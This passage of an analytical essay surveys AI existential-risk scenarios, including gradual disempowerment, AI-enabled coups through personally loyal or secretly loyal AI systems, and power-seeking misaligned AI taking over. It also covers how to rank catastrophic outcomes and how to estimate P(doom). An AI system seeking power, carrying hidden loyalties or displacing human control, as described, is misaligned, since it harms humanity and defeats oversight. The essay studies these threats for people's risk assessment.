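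*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risk, the usual story of an uncontrollable superintelligence, with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions add up. In the accumulative case, AI-driven fraud, surveillance, manipulation and economic instability each weaken society a little, until a shock that it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kulveit's scenario differs slightly, since a world in which people have lost their influence could remain orderly and rich. In both Kulveit's scenario and the accumulative one, every model involved might pass a safety test for whether a single model could cause a catastrophe.

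The obvious objection is that slow change gives people time to respond. Citizens would keep their votes and legal rights for years while the problem became visible, and past generations used both to limit child labour and pollution. Earlier automation also didn't disempower people. Machines replaced most farm workers, who moved into factories and offices, and countries that industrialised often became more democratic.

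Kulveit's reply to the historical argument is that those workers could move to other jobs because machines could do only some kinds of work. If AI can do nearly all of them, the comparison fails. The argument about time is harder to answer. Limiting child labour took a lot of organised effort, and the reformers had allies with economic power, including trade unions that could strike. People whose work nobody needs can't strike, but they would lose that power only towards the end of the process, so a population that acted early would still have it.

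So far the first link has barely appeared outside the software industry, since most executives still report that AI has had no effect on employment or productivity. This route is therefore slower than a takeover and gives voters more chances to interrupt it, though there is a danger that no particular year will look like the right time to do so.

### Seizure of power by people using AI

AI that is not misaligned at all can also be dangerous, if it does exactly what a dictator wants.

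Throughout history, rulers have depended on people who could refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners who wanted to preserve the Soviet Union sent tanks into Moscow, but their commandos would not storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In 1920, German officials and workers helped defeat the Kapp Putsch, a right-wing coup in Berlin, by refusing to work for the new government. Loyal AI systems would remove that check. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that the rest of the government then adopts. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

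The plotters also need rivals at home and abroad to be unable to stop them. Their AI systems must stay loyal, or the coup could end in an AI takeover instead. Aligning AI successfully makes a takeover by AI less likely but makes a coup easier.

Some prominent sceptics of AI takeover worry about centralized control of AI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that fears of an unstoppable AI are overblown. But according to TVW, he thinks that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will stand between people and nearly all their information. A report on the misuse of transformative AI from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent suffering on a vast scale, lists expansionist, stable totalitarianism and an unusually destructive war as the two most discussed catastrophes caused mainly by human decisions.

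Sceptics reply that power is rarely so concentrated. The leading American companies are only a few months apart, several countries have capable AI, and courts, opposition parties and armies would use AI too. This is a strong reason to doubt that a coup would succeed in an established democracy while the leading systems remain close. The argument is weaker if one project pulls far ahead, or if the government merges the companies, as it does in Take-Off and *AI 2027*. A dictator may not need a coup, because he or she already controls the police and needs only to make them more reliable.

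Measures against one route to catastrophe can make another more likely. Christiano wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can secure their models' weights and their research secrets, because a rival state might otherwise steal a superintelligence while its makers were trying to slow down. Strict secrecy and a small number of licensed projects would help prevent such theft, but they would also give a few officials and executives the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors fear. Outside inspectors with access to the projects could reduce both dangers if they stay independent of the government.

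### Mass destruction through misuse or war

AI can also cause a catastrophe by making existing forms of violence easier. For this kind of misuse to succeed, somebody has to want mass death, AI has to supply the knowledge or skill they lack, and the safeguards have to fail. The attacker still has to get materials and carry out the attack, and defences against it have to fail too. Few people both want to kill millions and know how. Most people with the training have careers, colleagues and something to lose, while people who want to kill on that scale are often disorganised. AI could give them the skill without the long education that normally comes with it.

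Even with better knowledge, an attacker needs equipment and practical experience, can make mistakes that reveal the plan, and faces police and public health agencies that may use AI themselves. These obstacles make misuse less likely to succeed, but a determined group can try more than once, so defenders have to stop nearly every attempt.

A nuclear war could start without anyone wanting mass death. If two nuclear powers each feared that the other's AI would soon be able to find their submarines or disable their command systems, each would have a reason to strike before it lost its deterrent. Each would also have a reason to let software handle warnings and responses, because human officers are slower. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A system designed to respond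 within seconds would have left no time for that judgment, though a well-designed one might also have raised fewer false alarms.

A war like this would lead to an existential catastrophe only if it escalated to weapons that kill on a global scale, the survivors failed to rebuild, and that failure was permanent. The Center on Long-Term Risk also considers a slower scenario that it calls "decay", in which structural failures make extinction more likely without any single decisive event.

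### Why killing everyone is so hard

If a disaster killed 99 percent of today's roughly 8 billion people, about 80 million would remain, roughly as many as were alive in the early first millennium BC. If it killed 99.99 percent, about 800,000 would remain. An attack that killed a billion people would warn everyone else, and a disease that spreads through travel would spread less easily once travel stopped. People on remote islands, in Antarctic stations and on submarines at sea would also be hard to reach.

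In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate disruption of the climate. They found that this would be extremely difficult in all three cases but could not rule it out. Among other things, an AI would have to aim to cause extinction, gain control of important physical systems, and keep itself running without human maintenance. An AI that killed everyone before robots could run power stations and chip factories would soon stop running too.

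This argument is strongest against the idea that terrorism or war would cause extinction. A terrorist group can usually surprise its targets only once, and warring states stop firing when they run out of weapons or people to give orders. Anyone who expects either to cause extinction has to explain what would kill people in places nobody attacked. The usual answers are that the survivors might be too few, too scattered or too short of food to recover, or that a second disaster might follow. Both are possible, but humans have recovered from very small populations before.

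The argument is much weaker against a takeover. An AI that had already defeated human institutions could wait until it no longer needed people. It could also kill them without trying, for instance by building so much industry that the planet became too hot for them. Christiano's worry about keeping the environment habitable is of this kind. A remote island that protects people from a disease would not protect them from a change in the whole atmosphere. Permanent control by AI systems or a dictator would be an existential catastrophe even if billions of people survived.

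## Criteria for ranking the worst outcomes

Judging whether a permanent dictatorship over 8 billion people is worse than a plague that kills most of them requires deciding what to measure. Nearly everyone cares how many people are affected, how badly, for how long, and whether the world can recover. People disagree more about who counts among the affected and whether happiness that never comes into being is a loss, and their answers to those two questions can reverse a ranking.

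### Scope and severity

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom sorted risks by scope, or how many people they threaten, and by intensity, or how badly each person would fare. Scope could be personal, local or global, and intensity endurable or terminal. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he renamed intensity "severity" and replaced "terminal" with "crushing". The new category covers death and also a permanent, drastic loss of quality of life, so it includes lifelong tyranny as well as massacre.

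| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Losing one hair | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | One extra car in traffic | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Warming of 0.01 °C | A thinner ozone layer | A short-lived global tyranny |

The 2013 grid has two more rows for lasting harms. Trans-generational harms affect many generations, and pan-generational harms affect all or nearly all future ones. The loss of a single Picasso is trans-generational in scope and imperceptible in severity. An existential risk is at least pan-generational and at least crushing, so it is in the far corner of the grid.

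IEET's *A New Typology of Risks* criticises a related version that Bostrom published with Milan Ćirković for mixing space and time in its scope axis. A spill that poisons one valley for ten thousand years, for example, is local but affects hundreds of generations, so it belongs in two rows. Separate axes for place and duration would fix this.

A bigger problem for ranking worst cases is that existential catastrophes include outcomes as different as painless extinction and endless torture. Some risk ratings don't distinguish between them. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin scored the severity of AI scenarios up to 10, where 10 means that an existential catastrophe is certain to follow. Because the score reflects the probability of an existential catastrophe, it can't be used to tell which of two such catastrophes is worse. He entered question marks for futures that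 look fine to the people in them but contain, for example, suffering AI systems, because their scores depend on philosophical assumptions.

### Parfit's comparison

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the 99 percent war, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

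If only deaths count, most people are right to see a bigger difference between peace and a war that kills 99 percent of people than between that war and one that kills everyone, because the second war would kill only 80 million more. Parfit also counted everyone who would never be born. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is a few thousand years old. If all of that possible history were a single day, he wrote, only a fraction of a second would have passed. Bostrom calculates that a billion people at a time, for a billion years, each living about a century, makes 10^16 lives, more than a million times the number of people alive now. The survivors of the 99 percent war could still have those descendants.

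Parfit's claim that killing the last 1 percent is the greater loss holds only if the survivors of a 99 percent war are more likely than not to rebuild. Suppose that peace leads to the full 10^16 lives. If the survivors have a 90 percent chance of rebuilding, the war loses a tenth of those lives on average, and killing the survivors loses the other nine tenths. If their chance is only 10 percent, the war itself loses nine tenths. Bostrom thinks they probably would rebuild, since anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why nobody ever does. A rebuilt civilisation might still be worse than the old one, because its founders could have harsher values.

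The size of the loss also depends on what extinction is compared with. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, thinks it should be compared with a future in which its cause never occurred. When a bus kills a young woman, we judge her loss by the life she would have had if the bus had never hit her, not by the few weeks she might have survived with terrible injuries. Similarly, he points out that a disaster that only just failed to kill everyone would probably leave a few survivors who died out soon afterwards, and compared with that outcome, the loss from extinction is almost nothing. His comparison is harder to make for a slow cause such as climate change, which is already part of history.

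### People who do not exist yet

Parfit's argument, as Bostrom develops it, fits the total view, on which the value of a future is the sum of the value of all the lives in it, and each life counts the same whenever it is lived. Bostrom admits that he is simplifying. *Population ethics and existential risk* (Ord 2020) compares the total view with averaging views, on which the average wellbeing of lives or generations matters, and with person-affecting views. On an averaging view, another million generations add value only if they are happier than the ones before.

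On person-affecting views, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and somebody who is never born misses nothing. On the strictest version, only people alive now count, and extinction is terrible because it kills all 8 billion of them. The difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people is then larger than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone. Parfit said most people also believe this.

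Many people are attracted to a weaker principle, the procreation asymmetry, which holds that creating a miserable life makes the world worse but creating a happy one makes it neither better nor worse. For example, a couple who know that their child would live in constant agony have a strong reason not to have it, but most people don't think couples have a duty to produce happy children. Some philosophers have concluded that the asymmetry favours extinction, because any long future would contain some miserable lives and the happy ones would not offset them.

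Mogensen argues that this does not follow, and uses an example from the philosopher John Broome. The numbers are welfare over a whole life.

| | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5 | Never born |
| Unequal | 5 | 1 |
| Equal | 4 | 4 |

Unequal only adds a life worth living to Alone, so by the asymmetry it is not worse than Alone. Equal has the same two people as Unequal, with more welfare and a fairer split, so it is better than Unequal. Equal is therefore not worse than Alone. Yet Afryea has one point less in Equal than in Alone, and the only other change is that Beom-seok's happy life has been added, which was supposed to make no difference. Anyone who accepts the asymmetry therefore has to accept that adding a happy life can cancel out a loss, even though it does not by itself make the world better. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" and takes it as a reason to reject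 the principle.

For those who keep the asymmetry, happy lives can also offset some miserable ones, so a mixed future need not be worse than extinction. But happy lives can offset good things as well, so even if every future life were well worth living, they would struggle to show that survival was better than extinction. A planner who holds this view may be unable to rank extinction against most long futures.

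In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley uses imagined cases in which one person divides into two to argue that all person-affecting views either face the same kind of problems as their rivals or turn out not to be very person-affecting. This will persuade people who trust their judgement about such cases. Those who don't may still find it hard to answer Ord, who argues that person-affecting views often lead to conclusions that are hard to believe, particularly about the value of avoiding bad lives.

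Extinction can also be bad for reasons other than the loss of future happiness. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw humanity's future as a vast shared project that includes science, art and the hope of a more just society. Parents want their grandchildren to have grandchildren, and people who have inherited a civilisation may owe it to their ancestors to pass it on. These reasons support preventing extinction without relying on an estimate of 10^16 future lives, but they don't establish how much worse extinction is than a thousand-year dark age.

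### Suffering as the measure

In *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor object that the term "existential risk" lumps together events that end humanity and events that fill the future with misery. They define s-risks as risks of suffering in cosmically significant amounts, where "significant" is relative to the future suffering that people could expect and influence. Tobias Baumann, quoted in Knutsson's *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025), instead requires the suffering to be severe and to vastly exceed all suffering that has occurred on Earth so far. The two definitions can give different results. If humanity settled a million planets and life there were somewhat better than today, total suffering would easily exceed all past suffering, but it might be no more than people expected.

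S-risks and existential risks overlap but are not the same. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already has 10^35 happy ones. That is one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, which on today's Earth would mean less than one unhappy person. On the total view, this future is extremely good. But 10^25 is about a hundred trillion times the number of humans who have ever lived, and someone who gives priority to suffering could think the event the worst that ever happened. Painless extinction, by contrast, would be an existential catastrophe with hardly any suffering.

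DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts s-risks by cause into incidental, agential and natural. An incidental s-risk is a side effect of pursuing something else. A misaligned AI might run detailed simulations of the Earth's past for research, or create useful programs that can suffer. Agential s-risks involve intentional harm. An agent might threaten to create suffering to extort a more compassionate rival. Natural s-risks need no agent. Evolution has already produced vast numbers of animals that starve or are eaten alive.

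An indifferent AI could accidentally create happy programs as easily as miserable ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay acknowledges this but argues that people value only a narrow range of things highly, while many arrangements of matter would amount to severe suffering. That may be right, but nobody knows how to count those arrangements or whether a program can suffer at all.

Althaus and Gloor compare reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets for all possible futures, good and bad. Whether reducing the risk is worthwhile depends on a person's exchange rate, the amount of happiness needed to make up for a given amount of suffering. Suppose the future will contain a thousand units of happiness for each unit of suffering. Someone whose exchange rate is 100 to 1 should want humanity to survive, but someone whose rate is 10,000 to 1 should not. Althaus and Gloor report that some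 prominent members of the effective altruism movement expect a ratio of a million to one. They think this is far too optimistic, partly because so little is known and partly because technology has already made things worse for farm animals. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of astronomical future suffering*, thinks that settling space would probably increase total suffering. He recommends working to make such a future good if it happens, rather than trying to influence whether it happens.

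Negative utilitarians go further and count only suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart made the best-known objection in 1958, that they should approve of a weapon that kills everyone instantly and painlessly. Mogensen notes that this argument has a gap, because wild animals would go on suffering after humans were gone. Few philosophers are negative utilitarians today, but the milder idea that suffering calls for a response in a way that missing pleasure does not is much more common.

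Knutsson reaches a similar position through the ethics of risk. Most people would accept the risk of driving slightly faster through town to get an injured stranger to hospital, but not to make somebody's pleasure more intense. He thinks that bringing about a huge future population resembles the second case. Some future beings may suffer terribly, they cannot consent, and the happy beings who would justify the risk would live in a different possible future. He also denies that missing happiness is a disaster, since nobody thinks a lifeless planet needs rescuing. The analogy is weaker for extinction, though, because nobody on a lifeless planet ever had projects to lose. The objection about consent would also apply to having children, since every parent exposes a child to a risk of severe suffering without asking.

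### Four outcomes and five measures

The outcomes below are simplified to make their differences clear. Except for extinction, each lasts a billion years on Earth, with a billion people alive at any time once conditions are stable.

- **Recoverable disaster:** War and hunger kill 99 percent of people. The survivors' descendants rebuild and live freely and well.
- **Painless extinction:** Everyone dies in their sleep, and no other intelligent beings take their place.
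- **Permanent tyranny:** Nobody dies, but nobody is ever free again, and life is barely worth living.
- **Suffering digital minds:** People are comfortable and govern themselves. Their economy runs on 10^25 conscious programs that suffer severely, with far too few happy beings to make up for it.

In the table, 1 is the least bad outcome and 4 the worst.

| What matters | Recoverable disaster | Painless extinction | Permanent tyranny | Suffering digital minds |
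|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| People alive now | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoiding suffering | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Humanity's potential | 1 | Tied | Tied | Tied |
| Human self-government | 1 | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 | 2 |

The disaster and the digital minds swap ranks between the top two rows. For people alive now, the disaster is worse than extinction if a violent death is more than about 1 percent worse than a painless one, because the disaster kills 99 percent of them and leaves the survivors in ruins. On the total view, those deaths matter very little compared with the billion good years that follow.

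Permanent tyranny ranks above extinction on total welfare only because its subjects' lives are assumed to be barely worth living. If a good life scores 100 and theirs score 1, the tyranny is worth 1 percent of a good future. If theirs score −1, it is far worse than extinction. Nobody can judge the quality of imaginary lives that precisely, so the order of these two outcomes is unreliable.

The ties in the row for potential reflect Bostrom's view that permanent stagnation and flawed futures are comparably serious to extinction. The last row counts only human self-government. Someone who thinks the digital minds are people too, and therefore slaves, would move that future to the bottom.

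No two outcomes come in the same order in all five rows, but the row for people alive now accounts for most of the disagreement. Without it, the recoverable disaster is less bad than the tyranny and the digital minds on every measure, although it kills by far the most people alive today by violence. There is also good reason to discount that row, because it leaves out the agony of anyone created next year, and few people think it would be fine to bury waste that will poison a town in 2200. Someone who responds by adopting the asymmetry would put the digital minds last, and would then have trouble ranking extinction.

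Extinction also ranks anywhere from least bad to joint worst, depending on whether the criterion is lost happiness, lost potential or suffering. This makes it an awkward choice for the standard worst case.

### Better futures

A related argument is that humanity could survive and still lose nearly as much value as if it hadn't. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) defines surviving as the chance of avoiding a future worth roughly nothing, and flourishing as how good the future is if humanity survives. It counts both extinction and a takeover by misaligned AI as failures to survive. *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) uses a simple model in which the expected value of the future is surviving multiplied by flourishing.

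MacAskill gives an example close to his own views, with an 80 percent chance of survival and a surviving future 10 percent as good as the best feasible one. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 percent of the best. Removing every threat to survival would raise that to 10 percent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 percent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Improving the surviving future from 10 percent to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing every threat to survival.

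The result depends heavily on the inputs. The last row below is not MacAskill's.

| Chance of survival | Value of a surviving future | Gain from perfecting flourishing, relative to guaranteeing survival |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 10 percent | 36 times |
| 95 percent | 5 percent | 361 times |
| 99 percent | 1 percent | 9,801 times |
| 80 percent | 90 percent | 0.4 times |

Flourishing offers the larger gain whenever its figure is lower than the one for survival. MacAskill defends a low figure by arguing that only a narrow range of futures are really good, and that people are unlikely to reach one by default. He thinks even a world like today's without poverty, war or disease could be far below what is feasible. He also argues that a world that only just escapes extinction is probably badly run, so saving it gains less than the average suggests.

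Someone who holds the total view can easily accept the 10 percent figure, because a civilisation on one happy planet is tiny compared with one that fills a galaxy with happy lives. Someone who thinks ten billion free and contented people are already most of what matters would put the figure nearer 90 percent, and should then care more about survival. Knutsson makes a more basic objection, that nobody suffers a disaster when happiness fails to appear. MacAskill's main doubt is whether people can improve flourishing, so he claims only that work on it has roughly comparable priority to work on survival. An improvement would also have to last, which depends on the disputed idea that people alive now can lock in features of the distant future.

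Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Bostrom already counts it as an existential catastrophe if a technologically mature civilisation permanently realises only a small part of its possible value. A future with 10 percent of that value might qualify, even if its inhabitants found it pleasant. MacAskill adds the claim that such a future is the likely result even if nothing visibly goes wrong.

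MacAskill's calculation also treats failure to survive as the worst outcome, with a value of zero. But if nine in ten surviving futures are worth 10 percent of the best one, and the tenth is as bad as the best one is good, the average is slightly below zero, and survival is worse on average than failing to survive. MacAskill accepts that s-risks could be the top priority under some values, though he mostly leaves such futures aside.

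### Whether AI successors would matter

Giving an AI takeover a value of zero assumes that the lives of the AI systems that replaced people would have no worth. Bostrom allows that they might have worth. He sees no reason to think that membership of a biological species is what people value, so it might be no loss if people's descendants changed themselves beyond recognition. But he also describes a future in which machines without conscious experience replace people. That future could be enormously rich and, as he puts it, "in a relevant sense uninhabited".

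Philosophers also disagree about what a being needs in order to matter morally. Mogensen explains that many require sentience, the capacity for good or bad experiences. Others think that consciousness is enough without pleasure or pain, and some think that having preferences is enough without consciousness. On that last view, a system with no inner life could still lose something when people frustrated its goals. Digital minds could also be far happier or more miserable than any human, and anyone could copy them easily, so they might largely determine how good or bad the future is.

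A takeover therefore has no fixed rank among outcomes. On the total view, successors with billions of years of happy life might make up for the deaths of 8 billion people many times over. Successors without conscious experience would make the takeover as bad as extinction, and successors that suffer would make it worse. If only people alive now count, the successors' feelings don't matter, and the takeover is as bad as what happens to those people.

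Some philosophers think something would be lost even if the successors were as happy as humans would have been, because humanity is valuable in itself, much as an old cathedral is worth more than an equally useful new building. The philosopher James Fanciullo rejects such theories, arguing that the additional values they propose will inevitably lead to conflicts. If he is right, the only losses from replacement are the harm to the people replaced and any shortfall in the successors' welfare.

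How the change comes about could matter as well. Mogensen suggests that future beings might count as human if people could have endorsed each step that led from us to them, especially the changes in values. By this test, a population that gradually chose to move into computers would have survived, but one that was killed and replaced by its machines would not have, even if the resulting minds were identical.

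Asking AI systems whether they feel anything cannot settle the question, because a system trained on human writing can produce fluent descriptions of joy or pain either way, and researchers have no agreed test. Even someone who expects AI systems to be worthy successors has little reason to hurry. Bostrom considers a delay of even several million years brief on the total view, whereas nobody could undo a mistaken handover to machines that feel nothing. The case for waiting is weaker if humanity is likely to destroy itself in the meantime.

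## Putting probabilities on catastrophe

How hard a government should work to prevent an outcome depends on how likely it is as well as how bad it would be. People in the AI world use the slang term P(doom) for their own estimate of the probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable disaster. Published estimates range from below 0.01 percent to 99.99 percent. Part of that spread is real disagreement about AI, and the rest comes from people answering different questions or using methods that push the estimate up or down.

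### Multiplying the steps of one route

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, splits one route to catastrophe into six steps. It concerns APS systems, Carlsmith's term for AI systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would help those plans, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. The report gives each step a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have come true, so multiplying the six gives the chance of the whole chain by 2070.

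| Step | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65 percent | 65 percent |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80 percent | 52 percent |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40 percent | 21 percent |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65 percent | 14 percent |
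| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40 percent | 5.4 percent |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95 percent | 5.1 percent |

Carlsmith put step 3 at only 40 percent, although he expected full control of a system's aims to be very difficult, because a system has to behave well only in the situations it meets. He thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might largely achieve that. He also put step 5 at 40 percent, because a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the defeat of the whole species.

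Reasonable people differ most on steps 3 and 5. A reader more worried than Carlsmith might raise both from 40 to 70 percent and get a total of 16 percent. A less worried reader might lower both to 20 percent and get 1.3 percent. Neither change looks extreme, but the totals differ by a factor of twelve. When Carlsmith entered his own low and high figures for every step, the total ran from about 1 to about 40 percent. He also says his central estimate moves between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

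Someone who looks at the AI systems of late 2026 and now considers steps 1 and 2 certain gets a total of 10 percent, without becoming any more pessimistic about whether such systems are dangerous. Carlsmith raised his own total to more than 10 percent in May 2022, but he did not publish new figures for the report's separate steps.

The method also has its own biases. People find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier steps have come true, so they treat the steps as less connected than they are. Suppose that controlling AI is either hard or easy, with even odds. If it is hard, three bad things each have an 80 percent chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 20 percent chance. Someone who doesn't know whether control is hard or easy will put each at 50 percent and multiply to get 12.5 percent. But the correct answer is the average of 0.8^3 and 0.2^3, which is 26 percent. Once the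 first bad thing has happened, control is probably hard, so the other two become more likely.

The number of steps also affects the estimate. Few people like to assign 99 percent to a claim about the future, so each extra step tends to lower the total. Ten steps at 90 percent each multiply to 35 percent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith tried to correct for it by redoing his estimate with three steps, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He concedes that this proves little, since he had grown used to thinking in six steps.

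A long list of ways to survive also lowers the estimated risk of catastrophe. The philosopher John Hawthorne, who co-wrote *AI Survival Stories*, needs only two premises for his version of the argument for catastrophe. But the paper describes four ways for humanity to survive, and catastrophe follows only if all four fail. If each had an independent 50 percent chance of failing, the risk would be one in sixteen, or about 6 percent.

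In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates argues that people's intuitions about strings of conditional probabilities mislead them, and that low-risk worlds are more likely than most forecasters believe. If a catastrophe requires three steps, and each is equally likely to have a true probability of 10 or 70 percent, the average risk is 6.4 percent. But in half of all cases the risk is 0.7 percent or less, and in one case out of eight it is 34 percent. This is a good reason to find out which case is real, but not to relax in the meantime, because a person who can't tell the cases apart still faces the average risk of 6.4 percent.

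### Adding up several routes

Carlsmith's total covers only catastrophes caused by misaligned AI that seeks power, and he describes it as a lower bound even for those. A full estimate has to add the other risks, including AI that helps the wrong people take power and disasters from misaligned systems that don't seek power.

Safety engineers estimate the probability of an accident with fault trees, which they use for nuclear power stations, among other things. The engineer puts the accident at the top and works down through its possible causes. When several conditions must all hold, she joins them with an AND and multiplies their probabilities. When any one of several causes is enough, she joins them with an OR and adds their probabilities, less any overlap. For example, two independent causes with a 10 percent chance each give a 19 percent chance that at least one occurs.

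*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents such a tree for an AI that improves itself until it can dominate the world. The upper part consists entirely of ANDs: a superintelligence must be possible, somebody must build the system that grows into one, containment must fail, people's attempts to give it safe goals must fail, the AI must not make its own goals safe, and it must not be deterred from acting on unsafe ones. The ORs come lower down, for example where the tree lists different ways a project could build the first system. The risk rises with the number of ways to build it and falls with the number of ways to contain it.

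Barrett and Baum put no numbers in the tree because they thought estimating them rigorously would take much more research. They wanted to show where people could intervene, for instance with review boards for risky projects or restrictions built into the AI. A tree without numbers can show this, but not which intervention would help most.

A project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, took the opposite approach and let users enter their own probabilities. Herrington describes the result in *We made a map of the doom debate*. It is an interactive tree that splits the future into non-overlapping cases. At each fork, users set how likely each case is and how likely disaster would be in it. The forks cover whether AI makes the disaster more likely at all, whether most of the danger comes from one AI or several, whether that one AI understands the danger it is causing, and whether it expects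 the disaster to happen. Users can also choose which disaster to consider and over how many years.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 60 percent chance that AI makes an existential catastrophe more likely within 30 years. She puts the risk at 30 percent in the third of those cases where one AI dominates, and at 15 percent in the two thirds where there are several AIs. The weighted average is 20 percent. In the remaining 40 percent of futures, she puts the risk at 2 percent. Her total risk is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 2, or 12.8 percent.

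The map also shows which of her opinions affects her total most. Raising the 20 percent by ten points would raise her total by six points, while raising the 60 percent by ten would raise it by only 1.8. So an argument about how dangerous AI is in the bad cases deserves more of her time than one about how common those cases are. The map can also be used to compare two people. Sometimes agreeing on one point would move their totals further apart, because the person who is gloomier overall is more hopeful on that point.

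Building the tree also made its makers notice a case they had overlooked, in which a well-meaning AI makes a catastrophic mistake. They had been assuming that a dangerous AI must want the harm it causes, and they now consider such a mistake much more likely than before. Readers of the post objected that the forks skip what they disagree about most, such as how hard alignment is, how fast takeoff will be, and whether governments will agree on a ban. The objection seems right. The arithmetic is correct for any set of forks, but users will just guess at forks they have no opinion about.

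Branching also biases estimates, but in the opposite direction. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that people gave a higher total probability to death from natural causes when the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately. Someone who lists twelve routes to catastrophe and puts 1 percent on each, because 1 percent feels like the smallest reasonable number, ends up near 12 percent, but might have said 3 percent if asked for a single overall estimate. An analyst can check for both biases by making the estimate both ways and trying to explain any difference.

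### Asking the researchers

Most of the percentages that politicians and journalists quote come from surveys. The longest-running series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. For the 2023 edition, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered the question with that wording, giving a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures. The question has no date, so it covers any time in the future.

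AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median had doubled to 10 percent and the mean had risen to 18.3 percent. The doubling exaggerates the change, because people answer such questions in round numbers and the median can only jump from one round number to the next. Across the three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, so the median would have been lower if a few had said 5 instead. A more informative figure is that 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. All of them answered before the events of 2026.

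The group invited 19,874 people, and about a tenth replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 answers. With so few replies, the survey can't settle what AI researchers as a whole believe. If everyone who ignored the email would have answered 1 percent, the true median would be 1 percent. People who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it, though the invitation also missed many people at the leading companies, who now publish less at these venues. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the previous edition and linked it to effective altruism, a movement that counts AI among the main threats to humanity. Katja Grace, who has led all four editions, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made the method look weaker than it is, and partly blamed her group's terse write-up of the 2022 survey.

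The choice of respondents can affect the result more than anything else. Before a public event about AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent to nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists several reasons for the difference, including a gap of more than two years and a small change of wording, but the most obvious is that these people had chosen to attend.

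Question wording shifts these surveys' dates for human-level AI by decades, but it barely affected the 2024 answers on extinction. The mean answer was 18.3 percent for the general question and 18.2 percent across all three versions.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes how researchers put the question to 241 language models from 33 developers in November 2026. The models learned from what people have written, including about these surveys, so their 10 percent estimate shows how common the figure has become and adds almost nothing to the evidence for it. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in another recent survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. This is weaker evidence of high risk than it seems, because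 a person could favour that whether they put the risk at 1 percent or 50 percent.

### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people would agree if they argued for long enough. It brought together AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records of predicting events such as elections and wars, and paid them for persuading one another over several months. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the results for human extinction caused by AI by 2100.

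| | Lower quarter | Median | Upper quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
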